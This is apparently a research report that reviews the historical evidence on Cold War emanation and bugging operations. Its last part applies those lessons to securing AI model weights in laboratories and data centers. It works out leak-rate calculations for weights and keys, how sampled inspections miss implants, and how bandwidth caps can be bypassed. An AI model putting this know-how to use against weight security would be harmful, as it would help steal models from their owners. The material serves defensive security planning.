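| Great Seal bug | Recovered device, FBI laboratory report | High | Little evidence of what the Soviets learned |
| Typewriter implants | 16 recovered devices, NSA history | High | No public damage assessment |
| New Moscow embassy | Devices in the structure, congressional reports | High on the bugging, low on how the system worked | Anonymous officials gave most of the technical details |
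| Moscow microwave beams | Measurements, diplomatic cables | High on the beams, low on their purpose | No recovered device that responded to them |
| Easy Chair in The Hague | Dutch security service files, prototypes | Fairly high | Conflicting distances |
| Varick Street test | NSA in-house accounts | Fairly high | Two accounts that repeat one story |
| Antenna at the Japanese hospital | NSA in-house accounts | Moderate | The antenna disappeared before anyone could examine it |
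| NSA's list of embassy operations | Leaked list and slide | Fairly high | Incomplete, with almost no sign of results |
| NSA's radar-read devices | Leaked catalog | Fairly high on the designs, moderate on their use | Unknown leaker, no named targets |
| RAFTER | Wright's memoir, a historian's research | Moderate | Wright is the source for most individual cases |
| ENGULF and STOCKADE | Wright's memoir | Low to moderate | No published document confirms the methods |

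### What classification removes

NSA released its 1972 paper on TEMPEST in September 2007, with large parts blacked out. After the discussion of sound, the headings "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies" survive, but NSA withheld the text under them. Seismics presumably concerned vibrations that travel through floors and walls. Fifteen years after the 1972 paper, officials told reporters that steel beams in the new Moscow embassy could pick up the vibrations of code machines. The heading makes that claim more plausible, because NSA evidently already considered vibration worth its own section in 1972.

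Next to the gaps, NSA printed the legal grounds for withholding the text, including a law that protects intelligence sources and methods. That law would cover both techniques that American agencies used and what the Americans knew about Soviet techniques, so the missing passages may describe either.

NSA has released three editions of its Gunman history. Black bars show where text is missing from the redacted classified edition, but the two public editions don't mark what was left out. In the classified edition, Maneki writes that NSA's director believed the CIA would mishandle the plan "because", and the reason is blacked out. The public 2012 edition ends the sentence before that word.

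| Subject | Classified edition, with deletions | 2012 public edition | 2018 public edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ally's bug | Most details blacked out | NSA learned of it in August 1983; not in a typewriter | Same as 2012 |
| State Department's attitude to security | "Lax" | No comment | A "lower priority" than for NSA |
| Protection against tampering | Plastic bags, other details blacked out | Plastic bags | Also coatings, marked staples and light sensors |
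| State Department damage assessment | Cited in a note, with the passage blacked out | No mention | No mention |
| Searches at other embassies | Apparently blacked out | No mention | NSA investigated embassies worldwide |

Readers of only the 2012 edition would not know that the State Department had assessed the damage. In the 2018 edition, Maneki counts bugged typewriters only in Moscow and Leningrad. The worldwide search may have found nothing, or NSA may still be keeping the results secret.

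Secrecy does not explain all the changes. The classified edition quotes an NSA employee who said that the CIA or the State Department would not have publicized the bug if they had found it. NSA left that remark readable when it released the redacted text, but Maneki omits it from the 2012 edition. She also changes a statement that intelligence agencies did not cooperate or share information to say that they made "only limited progress". These changes make the public history more polite toward other agencies, and all three editions praise NSA's own work.

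### Wright's pension and the Spycatcher lawsuit

Most of what the public knows about ENGULF and STOCKADE comes from Peter Wright, who had a grievance against MI5 and needed money. *To Catch a Spy* (Robarge, 2025), a review by the CIA's chief historian of Tim Tate's book about the *Spycatcher* affair, explains that MI5 had promised to count Wright's 14 years in a naval scientific service toward his pension. MI5 later refused, leaving him with 60 percent of what he expected. He moved to Australia and first gave his information to the journalist Chapman Pincher for a share of the proceeds, and the television producer Paul Greengrass later ghostwrote *Spycatcher* for him.

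The National Archives' *The Spycatcher affair* reproduces a 1981 British government memo that also mentions the grievance. It says Wright wanted credit for earlier service, although it puts that service in the Army. The memo also casts some doubt on his consistency. Wright publicly accused Roger Hollis, a former head of MI5, of spying for the Soviets, but according to the memo he had not been among those who said at the time that they thought Hollis was guilty. The memo concludes that Wright was almost certainly Pincher's main source on Hollis, so Pincher's book does not independently confirm Wright's on that subject.

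The British government spent about £3 million trying to stop the memoir, but this does not show that the contents were true, because the government's case did not depend on their truth. It argued that Wright owed the Crown lifelong confidentiality, and it refused to answer questions in court about his specific allegations. According to an internal minute of September 1986, this duty should prevent publication "whether the allegations are true or false".

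The judgments do not help establish whether MI5 listened to an Egyptian cipher machine either, because neither ruling depended on it. In March 1987, an Australian judge ruled against the government, largely because it had let so much of the same information appear elsewhere. In October 1988, Britain's highest court upheld the principle of lifelong confidentiality and condemned Wright for "heinous treachery", but refused to keep restraining a book that people could already buy abroad. The lawsuit made the book a bestseller and Wright a millionaire.

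Robarge criticizes Tate for too often using Wright's memoir as his only direct source on MI5's activities, but his own review repeats Wright's story that the Great Seal bug had baffled American scientists. That story is doubtful because the FBI had working replicas by December 1952. MI5's authorized history is also hard to check, because its notes cite only "Security Service Archives" rather than particular documents.

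### The unnamed ally, Haseltine and the catalog

Crypto Museum relies on one writer, Alexander Korolkov, for its claim that France was the ally whose warning led to Project Gunman. He says the French found their bug in January 1983, which fits NSA's statement that it learned of the ally's bug that August. But Crypto Museum says the French device was similar to the typewriter implants, while Maneki says the ally's bug was very different. France is a reasonable guess, but NSA has not confirmed it.

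Eric Haseltine's book about the Moscow embassy relies heavily on the recollections of Charles Gandy, the NSA engineer. Some details in retellings of Gandy's story differ from NSA's history. Boing Boing's *Ingenious Cold War keylogger the Russians used to bug Selectric typewriters* (2019) says that all the embassy's equipment went back to the United States, but NSA at first replaced only about 50 of some 250 typewriters. It also quotes an IEEE Spectrum article that says the bug was found after tens of thousands of fruitless X-rays. Maneki reports that the team had used 10,000 sheets of film.

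Sources disagree even about the coil that revealed the implant. Gandy thought it was a transformer that reduced the voltage for something inside the typewriter, and Maneki also mentions a transformer. Crypto Museum instead describes a small foil capacitor that drew power from the mains. Engineers could examine that part on a bench, but they cannot check Gandy's much larger claim about the Moscow beams that way.

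Der Spiegel did not say who supplied the NSA catalog, and nobody has publicly established whether it came from Snowden or another leaker. Readers therefore cannot tell how the leaker obtained the pages or what he or she left out. The cover names VAGRANT and DROPMIRE appear both in the catalog and in Snowden's documents, but this is limited evidence that the catalog is genuine, because newspapers had printed both names before it came out and a forger could have copied them. Still, the catalog is probably genuine, since NSA did not call it a forgery when reporters asked, and outside researchers have since built devices that work on the same principle.

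### The 2026 memo and the request to GAO

Members of Congress also rely on this incomplete record. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote a memo on TEMPEST for Senator Ron Wyden, whose office released it with a letter in March (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). The researchers used only unclassified or declassified documents, academic papers and some trade publications, and found no information about a uniform federal policy for reducing the risk.

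A 1981 policy made each agency head responsible for managing TEMPEST risks, but the researchers could not tell how widely it applied or whether agencies had carried it out. The Defense and Energy Departments mention TEMPEST in their rules, but it is unclear whether either checks compliance. The government may have a common policy that does not appear in the memo, because the technical specifications are not public and other rules may be secret too.

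Six of the memo's first eleven footnotes cite NSA's 1972 paper, and two of its other footnotes cite trade blogs. The memo's use of these sources leads to mistakes. It cites one of the blogs for the claim that an antenna could pick up a device's signals from up to a mile away. NSA's paper gives half a mile or more for signals in open air, and a mile or more only for signals carried along wires and pipes. The memo also cites NSA's paper for safe zones of "many hundreds of feet", but the readable parts of that paper mention no zone extending more than 200 feet.

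On March 4, Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate. GAO had last reviewed the subject in 1986, when it recommended that the Defense Department clarify its TEMPEST policies. According to the memo, GAO does not appear to have examined whether the protections worked. The two legislators want GAO to assess the threat and the government's defenses, and to consider whether manufacturers should build protection into phones and computers. They also ask whether the government could safely release more information.

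In *Brown, Wyden Urge Federal Watchdog to Investigate an Unmonitored Surveillance Technique* (Office of Congresswoman Shontel Brown, 2026), Brown says the government has known about the threat for years and "failed to act". The letter does not cite a recent attack on the public or a company, so it is better evidence of concern in Congress than of how often such attacks happen.

### What the known cases leave out

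An operation enters the public record only if somebody finds a device, leaks a document or tells the story. Successful operations that remain secret are missing, so a reader will underestimate how often states use these methods. Agencies also seldom publicize failed attempts, so any single attempt looks more likely to succeed than it is.

Suppose a service makes 20 attempts and 5 succeed, but the public learns of only 3 successes and 1 failure. The apparent success rate is 75 percent, when the real one is 25 percent. The other 2 successes also remain unknown to the public. The record can therefore make these methods look both rarer and more dependable than they are.

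Known devices are probably also easier to find than those that remain hidden, so they give too low an estimate of how well the best ones are concealed. The technician who found the first typewriter implant told NSA's historians that it was luck, and that after so many X-rays he could easily have missed it. Suppose inspectors have a one-in-eight chance each year of finding a bug. It would last eight years on average, about as long as the typewriter operation, and the chance that it survives five years of inspections would be

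(7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.51

Finding nothing for five years would therefore only halve the odds that a bug is present. A bug's real chance of going undetected may be higher, because the eight-year figure comes from an operation that inspectors eventually discovered.

Passive collection is especially easy to miss because it puts nothing in the target's rooms. If the American officer in Japan had inspected the area a day or two later, there would be no record of the hospital antenna. NSA's paper also mentions other "mysterious finds" in the Soviet bloc, dating back to 1953, without explaining them. A list of known devices therefore probably understates passive collection relative to implants.

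The public record also lags behind events. Wright's account of the 1956 operation against the Egyptian embassy appeared 31 years later, and NSA released its account of the 1943 Varick Street test after 64 years. This delay may explain why few operations since about 2010 are known. Such operations may also have become rarer because, according to the Congressional Research Service, ordinary hacking now usually gives attackers direct access to data. We cannot tell from the published cases how much of the shortage each cause explains.

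China is nearly absent from these cases, except as a target when Dutch and CIA officers tried to bug its embassy in The Hague. Most of the evidence comes from American and British files, leaks and former officials, and the public knows about many Soviet devices because Americans found them in their own buildings. A Chinese operation would become known only if its target found and disclosed it, or if somebody involved talked. The lack of Chinese cases is weak evidence that China does not use these methods, and anyone judging by published cases alone will probably underestimate its activity.

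## What access each operation needed

In every published case where the collector recovered text or speech and the distance is known, the receiver was within a few hundred meters of the target or attached to a wire leading out of it. In most cases, the collector was also the target's host government or, less often, had its support.

The table covers the main cases. Varick Street and the CIA's 1951 experiment were American tests of American machines, so nobody had to hide.

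| Case | Receiver | Hardware inside, and how it got there | Who controlled the surroundings | Time undetected | How the target or the public learned | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varick Street test, 1943 | About 80 feet away | None | United States | Not applicable | Not applicable | 75 percent of the plaintext |
| Great Seal bug, 1945–1952 | Near the house, exact distance unknown | Cavity microphone, as a gift | Soviet Union | 7 years | Chance radio intercepts, then a search | Speech, value unclear |
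| CIA line test, 1951 | A quarter mile along the wire | None | United States | Not applicable | Not applicable | Plaintext |
| ENGULF, 1956 | On the telephone line | Altered telephone, by repair crew | Britain | Unknown | Soviet sweep, by Wright's account | Cipher machine settings |
| RAFTER, from 1958 | Next-door flat to several miles | None | Britain | Unknown | Memoir | Which broadcasts a suspect heard |
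| Easy Chair in The Hague, 1958–1959 | 125 or 250 meters away | Bug in a desk, through the supplier | Netherlands, helping the CIA | At least 6 months | Unknown whether the Soviets found it | Speech |
| STOCKADE, 1960–1963 | On the telegraph cable, distance unknown | Probably none | Britain | About 3 years | Unknown whether the French found it | Telegrams in both directions |
| Antenna in Japan, 1962 | About 100 feet away | None known | Japan | Unknown | Routine inspection | Unknown |
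| Moscow microphones, found 1964 | Unknown | Over 40 microphones, probably during building work | Soviet Union | Unknown | Physical search | Unknown |
| Moscow microwave beams, about 1953–1979 | Nearby buildings | Unknown | Soviet Union | Unknown | American instruments | Unknown |
| Typewriter implants, 1976–1984 | Nearby, exact distance unknown | 16 implants, probably at customs | Soviet Union | Almost 8 years | An ally's warning, then X-rays | Typed text, amount unknown |
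| New Moscow embassy, 1979–1985 | Unknown | Devices in the structure, through construction | Soviet Union | Little or none | Construction staff and a defector | Nothing from the empty offices |
| NSA's embassy list, 2010 | Unknown | Implants in at least 21 of 50 entries, route unknown | United States | Unknown | Leak | One noisy fax image, otherwise almost unknown |

### Whether close access was always needed

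In some of these cases, nobody had to enter the target's rooms or handle its equipment. Bell's engineers read the Varick Street traffic from across the road. The CIA read plaintext from a signal line, and the British read French telegrams from a cable, apparently without anyone going into the embassy.

The Varick Street case still required a room 80 feet away. Cables are the harder test, because a wire can carry a signal much further than the same signal would travel through the air. A quarter mile is 1,320 feet, or 16.5 times the distance at Varick Street. In open air, a radio signal would lose power over the extra distance by a factor of

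16.5² ≈ 272

which is about 24 dB. A wire avoids this loss because it keeps the signal from spreading out in all directions. It has losses of its own, but the CIA could still read the text.

*Soft Tempest*, a paper on protecting NATO's computers, uses a separate term, "Hijack", for this kind of interception. It covers sensitive information that has leaked onto a power line, a ciphertext feed or any other electrical signal an attacker can reach. The attacker has to get to the wire but does not have to be near the machine. The CIA was testing its own line, but a foreign service would have had to find the right line and connect to it unnoticed.

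Nobody has published the location of the STOCKADE tap, but it was probably near the embassy. *Electromagnetic eavesdropping on computers* (Kuhn, 2002) describes the French plaintext as high-frequency crosstalk, and ordinary telephone wire weakens high frequencies quickly. At one megahertz, the loss is roughly 20 dB per kilometer, so after three kilometers only about a millionth of the power is left. Any equipment that received the telegraph pulses and sent out fresh ones would also have removed the plaintext. The British therefore had to tap the cable before it reached such equipment, which was easy because the Post Office owned the network.

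RAFTER worked from much further away. An aircraft could detect a badly designed receiver from up to twenty miles, but this revealed only that somebody was listening to a certain frequency. The text came from the Soviet broadcast, which anyone could record.

A true exception would be plaintext that escaped on a strong radio signal. NSA looked for this in American transmissions for years but had no proven case. *Soft Tempest* describes a related danger, called "Nonstop", in which a machine's data accidentally alter the signal of a nearby mobile phone or radar. None of the operations in the table is known to have worked this way.

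Collectors did not always need to get inside, but to recover text they needed a position near the equipment or a connection to its wiring.

### The advantage of the host state

The table lists eleven operations besides the two American tests. In ten of them, the collector was the government of the country where the target was, or was working with that government. The antenna in Japan is the only possible exception.

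Host states used different means. Britain controlled the telephone and telegraph lines, and the Soviet Union controlled customs, the construction contractor and the buildings around the embassy. In The Hague, the Dutch security service could put pressure on a furniture supplier. A foreign service would have had to recruit or deceive someone at each of these points, but a host could usually give an order.

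An embassy also depends on its host country for water, electricity and heat. A State Department employee who worked in the Moscow embassy's communications center told Maneki that the Soviets sometimes played games by shutting them off. No published case shows that the Soviets used a power cut to get a repairman inside, but the British got one into the Egyptian embassy in 1956 by arranging a fault on its telephone lines.

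Staff homes were even more exposed. The head of the communications center lived in an apartment outside the American compound. He would come home to find his freezer unplugged, shirts missing, or a dirty glass that had held liquor. He was sure the apartment was bugged, though he had no proof of who had been there.

A host country knows when its opponents' inspectors are coming because it issues their visas and watches the airport. If its listeners can turn their devices off, they can do so before a search. The inspector who found the Great Seal bug had to pose as a house guest to avoid alerting the Soviet listeners.

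A count of hidden microphones supports the same conclusion. In about 1956, the US government set up a committee on hidden listening devices. Within a few years it had gathered evidence of nearly 600 microphones in American installations, all of them overseas and about 90 percent behind the Iron Curtain. Inspectors presumably searched hardest there, which would raise the percentage. But Soviet agents could also reach American buildings in friendly countries, and few of the known microphones were in those buildings.

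### What states have done without it

Services working abroad usually relied on local services for access. In The Hague, the Dutch got the CIA's bug into the Soviet embassy. Peter Wright depended on the Canadian police in Montreal and on Australian intelligence for the SATYR bugs, and neither operation produced anything useful.

The dipole antenna in Japan may have been the work of a state acting alone. NSA says the Japanese government controlled the hospital, and if that government was responsible, this was another operation by the host country. If a third country put the antenna there, it got within 100 feet of an American cipher center on foreign soil, but it still needed somebody in the hospital. The wires ran through a solid wall, so the listeners probably had a room or cupboard on the other side with space for a receiver. How much they could read is unknown.

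There is better evidence from the First World War. Kuhn describes how the German army used valve amplifiers to listen to British, French and Russian field telephones from across the front lines. He dates this to 1914 in one place and 1915 in another. The telephones used one wire and sent the return current through the ground, where it spread out. If a current I enters the soil at a stake, the voltage at a distance r is about

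V = ρI / (2πr)

where ρ is the resistivity of the soil. Suppose the current is one milliampere and the resistivity is 100 ohm-meters, a common value. The voltage is then about 160 millionths of a volt at 100 meters and 80 millionths at 200 meters. A listener who put one stake in the ground at each distance would pick up the difference, 80 millionths of a volt, which is why he needed an amplifier.

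The Germans had no control over the enemy's side of the line, but their own trenches were often within a few hundred meters of it, and the speech was not enciphered. In peacetime, embassies and cipher centers are rarely next to ground held by a hostile army.

The leaked NSA documents do not settle the question. The published embassy list has no entries for operations overseas, where another country would have been the host. NSA may have run many such operations and listed them in another document, or its overseas teams may have relied on allied services, as the CIA did in The Hague.

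In *Inside the Company* (1975), the former CIA officer Philip Agee describes a peacetime success by a foreign service. He says the agency's station in Montevideo, Uruguay, bugged the code room of the Egyptian embassy in the mid-1960s. The recordings revealed the settings of the embassy's Hagelin cipher machine, as in ENGULF, but this time the listeners were not from the host country. Agee's account needs the same caution as Wright's because it is also one man's memoir.

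Few such cases are public, which could be due to selection bias or the availability of easier methods. Maneki mentions the Walker spy ring, whose members had served in the US Navy and spied for Moscow for 17 years. With their help, the Soviets reportedly read over a million enciphered naval messages, about 160 a day, without needing an antenna near any American ship.

### Three costs to the attacker

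An attacker has to reach the site, stay undetected and turn the signals into text. Operations that were easy in one of these respects were often difficult in another.

The Soviets had easy access to the typewriters because the machines passed through Soviet customs, and each implant took only about half an hour to install. The CIA and the Dutch had a much harder time in The Hague. They had to wait for the Soviet embassy to order furniture, and their bug in the Chinese embassy became useless when the embassy moved. A passive receiver can be used without entering the target site, but somebody has to rent a room or park where it can pick up the signal.

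Staying undetected takes continuing effort. A passive receiver gives off very little, and its owner can remove it overnight, as somebody did in Japan. Anyone with a suitable receiver can detect a radio beam while it is on. An implant stays in the target's hands, so its designers have to prepare for every inspection it might face. The Soviets worked hard to hide their typewriter implants, using short bursts, filters, a nearly seamless metal bar and a remote off switch.

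That effort made the text much easier to recover, because the sensors were right next to the moving parts. By the cube law for magnetic fields, moving a sensor from ten meters away to one centimeter strengthens the field by a factor of

(1,000 / 1)³ = 1 billion

The Soviets still had to guess at some letters, but only because the implant compressed its output.

Bell's engineers could set up their receiver easily, but they took three or four hours to read an hour of recordings. To keep up with a cipher center that ran all day, they would have needed three or four such teams working around the clock. By 1973, American engineers could, in favorable conditions, amplify a leaking signal to drive a teletypewriter, which printed the plaintext as it arrived.

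STOCKADE seems to have been easy to carry out because the Post Office provided the cable, the tap was outside the embassy where French inspectors could not look, and the signal was already plaintext. But the operation depended on a mistake by the French, probably placing two cipher machines too close together, which the British could not have counted on finding.

### How the operations came to light

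Most of the important discoveries began with a warning. The Americans found the bugs in their typewriters after an ally discovered one in its own equipment, and construction staff and a defector warned them about the new embassy. British and American radio operators overheard Western officials in Moscow by chance through the Great Seal bug, but two searches for it failed before one succeeded.

Routine sweeps did poorly against the best devices. The US committee that counted the microphones admitted in every quarterly report to the National Security Council that methods of hiding devices were ahead of methods of finding them. Inspectors later found devices that a dozen earlier inspections had missed. Sweeps were still worthwhile against simpler bugs, since they found the nearly 600 microphones. Wright also says that a Soviet team found the altered telephone in the Egyptian embassy but left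 it there, so the Egyptians gained nothing from the discovery.

The typewriter case suggests that the inspectors' method was a bigger problem than how often they searched. They mostly looked for radio signals, when a full X-ray would have worked even with the implant turned off. In 1978, at least four of the embassy's roughly 250 typewriters contained implants. If inspectors had picked 44 typewriters at random, the number in NSA's first shipment, the chance of missing all four would have been

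(206/250) × (205/249) × (204/248) × (203/247) ≈ 0.46

so they would have had a 54 percent chance of picking at least one bugged machine. By 1984, with 13 bugged typewriters, the chance would have been about 92 percent. They would also have had to recognize the implant in the image. The technician who found the first one credited luck, but Maneki reports that he had prepared by taking a typewriter apart and working out where somebody could hide a bug. This let him take fewer and clearer X-rays.

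The antenna in Japan is the best example of a routine inspection that worked without a tip. The officer found it by walking around and looking. A search for radio transmissions would probably have missed it, because it only received signals.

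## What the record implies for AI laboratories and data centers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts operations that might steal model weights into five classes by skill and resources. The top class, OC5, consists of the few operations that the world's most capable states treat as their highest priorities. Security level 5 (SL5) is protection that could plausibly stop most OC5 operations. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year.

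The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, assumes that the top attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research. They spend years on the target, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that their state has built up over decades. Over three years, that budget comes to about $330,000 per person a year, so staff costs alone could use up most of it.

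### How well this attacker matches the history

Past operations support the assumption that attackers are patient. The Soviets could listen through the Great Seal bug for seven years and collect text from typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow for almost eight. They also put devices into the structure of the new embassy building years before any diplomat was due to work there.

States have also been far ahead of public research. Bell's engineers read a cipher center's traffic in 1943, 42 years before van Eck published his paper on computer screens. RAND gives the example of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack on ciphers that IBM had discovered by 1974 and NSA already knew about. The public learned of it only in the late 1980s.

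States do not always use custom hardware in their bugs. The typewriter implants contained a type of memory that NSA's engineers had never seen, but NSA's own radar-read devices cost $30 each, and at least some used only commercial parts so that nobody could trace them. A crude device found in a laboratory may therefore have been planted by a state.

Tampering before delivery has a long history. Besides the typewriters and the desk in The Hague, RAND cites Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the company and weakened its products, which let them read the secrets of dozens of countries for decades. AI laboratories also depend on a few suppliers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, notes that few companies make the key hardware,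 so buyers have less power to make demands.

The Soviets also designed their devices to defeat American inspections. They filtered the signals that American detectors were meant to pick up, turned implants off during searches and left loose diodes in concrete. Against this kind of attacker, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward.

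Inspectors who check only a sample of servers may miss the altered ones. If an attacker has altered 10 servers in a delivery of 10,000, inspectors who X-ray 500 at random have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to X-ray about 2,600. They would also have to recognize the implant. Circuits inside a typewriter's support bar were suspicious, but a server is full of circuits, so inspectors need an image of a clean one for comparison.

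The public record contains too few budgets and staff numbers to test the figures of 1,000 people and $1 billion. It also gives little reason to think an attacker could collect emanations equally well anywhere, because most known collectors were the state hosting the target or had that state's help. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret, but it warns that laboratories would be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organizations within their borders.

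### How long a model would take to leak

A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. The typewriter implant sent 4 bits per character, so a typist who entered five characters a second gave it 20 bits a second. At that rate, the model would take

8,000,000,000,000 / 20 = 400 billion seconds ≈ 12,700 years

A 256-bit encryption key would take

256 / 20 ≈ 13 seconds

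The Soviet implant could not have delivered a random key, even if somebody had typed it, because several characters shared each code and an analyst could not use context to tell which one had been typed. But any device that sends 20 reliable bits a second could deliver one.

Newer equipment is much faster. NSA's CTX4000 radar unit could recover signals across 45 megahertz. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that a channel with bandwidth B can carry at most

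C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits a second, where S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the signal is exactly as strong as the noise, S/N is 1 and the limit is 45 million bits a second. The model would then take about 178,000 seconds, or two days. If the signal has only a hundredth of the noise's power, the limit falls to about 650,000 bits a second, and the model would take almost five months.

A real operation would take longer than either of these times. Shannon's limit assumes a signal designed to carry data through noise, and equipment leaks by accident. The calculation also assumes that all the weights pass through one tapped line. NSA could read a screen with one device because the whole picture passed through one cable, but a large model runs on many chips with many links between them. If the weights are spread evenly over 1,000 links, one tapped link carries only a thousandth of them. A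 link may also send data faster than the collector can receive it. At 100 billion bits a second, a link is about 2,200 times as fast as a collector that receives 45 million bits a second.

Encryption would make the links even less useful to a collector. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, to encrypt everything they send one another. But an accelerator has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, just as the wartime mixer needed the plaintext in electrical form. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting them, but it requires extra computation, according to the Congressional Research Service memo from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden.

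The collector would therefore have to read the chip itself, and researchers have so far recovered only small parts of a model that way. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, a term it uses for methods that include collecting emanations. But side channels were among the subjects its experts disagreed about most.

### What a collector would look for first

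A collector with a slow channel would look for small secrets that give access to larger ones. RAND's example is a key that decrypts a model's weights or lets the collector log in to a system that holds them. RAND cites work by Genkin and colleagues, who used $3,000 worth of equipment to recover decryption keys from outside a room.

A decryption key is useless without a copy of the encrypted weights, which the attacker would have to get by hacking, bribery or theft. Similarly, in 1956 the microphone in the Egyptian embassy supplied only the cipher machine's settings, and Britain's GCHQ still had to intercept the messages.

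Passwords are even smaller than keys, and an attacker may not need to send anyone to collect them. RAND cites a 2023 paper by Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, who identified keystrokes with high accuracy from the sound picked up by a mobile phone's microphone. An attacker who puts malware on an employee's phone could record typing at the employee's desk and receive the recording over the phone network. A password may not be enough, however, because RAND recommends hardware security keys even at its second level of protection.

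Screens and conversations can reveal how a laboratory builds its models. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that people can memorize or read out algorithms and ideas, but not terabytes of weights. A ten-page description of a training method might contain 30,000 characters. Someone typing five characters a second would enter it in 100 minutes, and even the Soviet implant could have sent most of it in that time.

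Such descriptions may become more valuable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is mainly for laboratories close to fully automating AI research, and it expects that more of a model's value at that stage will come from the research it does inside the laboratory. A thief with only the ideas would still need the computers and data to train a model, but could use stolen weights almost immediately.

Anyone who can get close enough to plant a device may be able to steal the weights faster by copying them to a portable drive. At 200 million bytes a second, copying a terabyte takes about 83 minutes. The NSA's list of embassy operations had 12 entries for copied hard drives, as many as for computer screens.

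### Why a data hall is harder to read than an embassy

The methods that worked against embassies would have different chances of success in an AI laboratory's offices than in its data halls, the large rooms that hold its servers.

| Site | Who controls the surroundings | What a collector might read | Main difficulty for the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy | Host state | Screens, typing, speech, cipher machines | Shielded rooms and inspections |
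| Data hall at home | Operator and its own government | Keys, a model's structure | Distance, many machines, fast links |
| Laboratory office | Landlord and neighbors | Screens, typing, speech, passwords | Getting a room nearby |
| Data hall abroad | Host state | Keys, a model's structure | Encryption and tamper protection |

Thousands of machines run at once in a data hall, and their emissions mask one another. The Congressional Research Service memo from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden describes this masking as a side benefit of cloud computing. If 10,000 servers radiate equally, the signal from any one of them is about 40 dB weaker than the combined noise from the others. But if that server repeats the same calculation, a collector can average 10,000 repetitions to make the signal as strong as the noise.

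Masking worked poorly for computer screens because each screen repeats its signal at its own rate, which lets a collector tell the screens apart. It is unclear whether a collector could tell AI servers apart in the same way.

Guarded land is a more dependable defense. ModelSpy, which recovers a model's structure from a graphics card's radio emissions, works from up to six meters away. By the inverse-square law, a receiver at a fence 200 meters away would get about 1/1,100 as much power as one at six meters, a loss of 30 dB before counting any walls. An embassy in a city usually cannot keep strangers that far away.

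Shielding can reduce the signal much further. A shield that weakens it by 60 dB has the same effect as moving the receiver 1,000 times farther away. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires radio shielding around the rooms that hold protected systems and shielded racks for the servers that handle the most sensitive models. It also requires equipment that stops data from leaking along power lines. But a data hall needs a lot of power and cooling, and every cable or pipe that passes through the shield can let signals escape.

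An attacker might also make a server leak without planting hardware in it, though somebody would still have to put a receiver nearby. RAND cites research in which software made a computer's memory transmit on a Wi-Fi frequency and a disk cable transmit at 6 gigahertz. At an assumed 100 bits a second, such software could leak a 256-bit key in under three seconds but would need about 2,500 years for a terabyte. RAND also cites the security company ESET, which identified 17 sets of malware, all probably the work of states, that crossed into isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years.

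Radio leaks matter partly because they bypass limits on the network. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires hardware that caps how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights, so that a thief cannot copy the weights in a useful time even if nobody notices. It does not set the cap. To make the theft of one terabyte take ten years, the cap would have to be about

8,000,000,000,000 / 315,000,000 ≈ 25,000 bits a second

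The cap still allows more than 3,000 characters of text a second. But a radio implant that sent 45 million bits a second would bypass the network and transmit 1,800 times as much data as the cap allows, so the cap works only if the room also keeps radio signals from escaping.

### Offices and foreign data centers

A laboratory's offices are more like an embassy. They are often in a city, and staff read, type and discuss secrets there all day. A foreign service could rent the rooms next door or across the street. But it would not control the telephone lines, customs or building contractors in the laboratory's own country, whereas most of the services that spied on embassies did control these where the embassies stood.

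The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would turn offices with access to protected systems into something like a government secure room. The walls would have to block speech, and windows would be allowed only where safety codes require them. The standard would ban cameras, microphones, video calls and wireless devices, which would also keep out infected phones. Only people with the highest level of vetting could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would always have to be present.

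Many researchers would find these rules hard to work under. The standard allows a laboratory to apply fewer of the government's building requirements if it wants to protect only weights and keys, and not research ideas. This would be cheaper, but it could leave its conversations and screens easier to collect than its weights.

A laboratory with a data center abroad is in much the same position as the American embassy in Moscow, because the host state controls its surroundings. That state can also seize the building. RAND notes that during the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. An open seizure at least alerts the owner, and accelerators that erase their keys when someone tampers with them could keep the weights unreadable.

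The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers a state that hides hardware inside servers so well that even a trained inspector should miss it. The defenses are meant to keep the state from smuggling data past outsiders who monitor the data center's network for compliance with agreed rules. The paper argues that they become much cheaper if the defenders tolerate a low rate of leakage.

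That argument is sound for weights. At 1,000 bits a second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leak. But a 256-bit key would leak in a quarter of a second. Changing the key often would protect data encrypted later, but not a copy of the encrypted weights the attacker had already taken. A laboratory that accepts some leakage therefore has to protect its keys separately. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposes storing them in a part of the accelerator that the rest of the server cannot read.

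### What the 2026 proposals say about emanations

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* goes into the most detail about emanations, but it does not settle how strong the shielding on server racks should be, how to classify rooms by their TEMPEST risk, or how to isolate power and cooling systems that several protected areas share. It tells operators to follow a government document, TEMPEST/1-92. This appears to be the test standard that the United States released in 1999 without its emission limits, so a private company might need official help to find out whether its equipment passes. The standard would let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and raises the question of whether this would mean as much as government approval.

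In 2024, RAND recommended that stored model weights at security level 4 (SL4) be protected from eavesdropping and "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". For SL5, it added measures such as injecting noise and varying the timing of operations, but said that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time.

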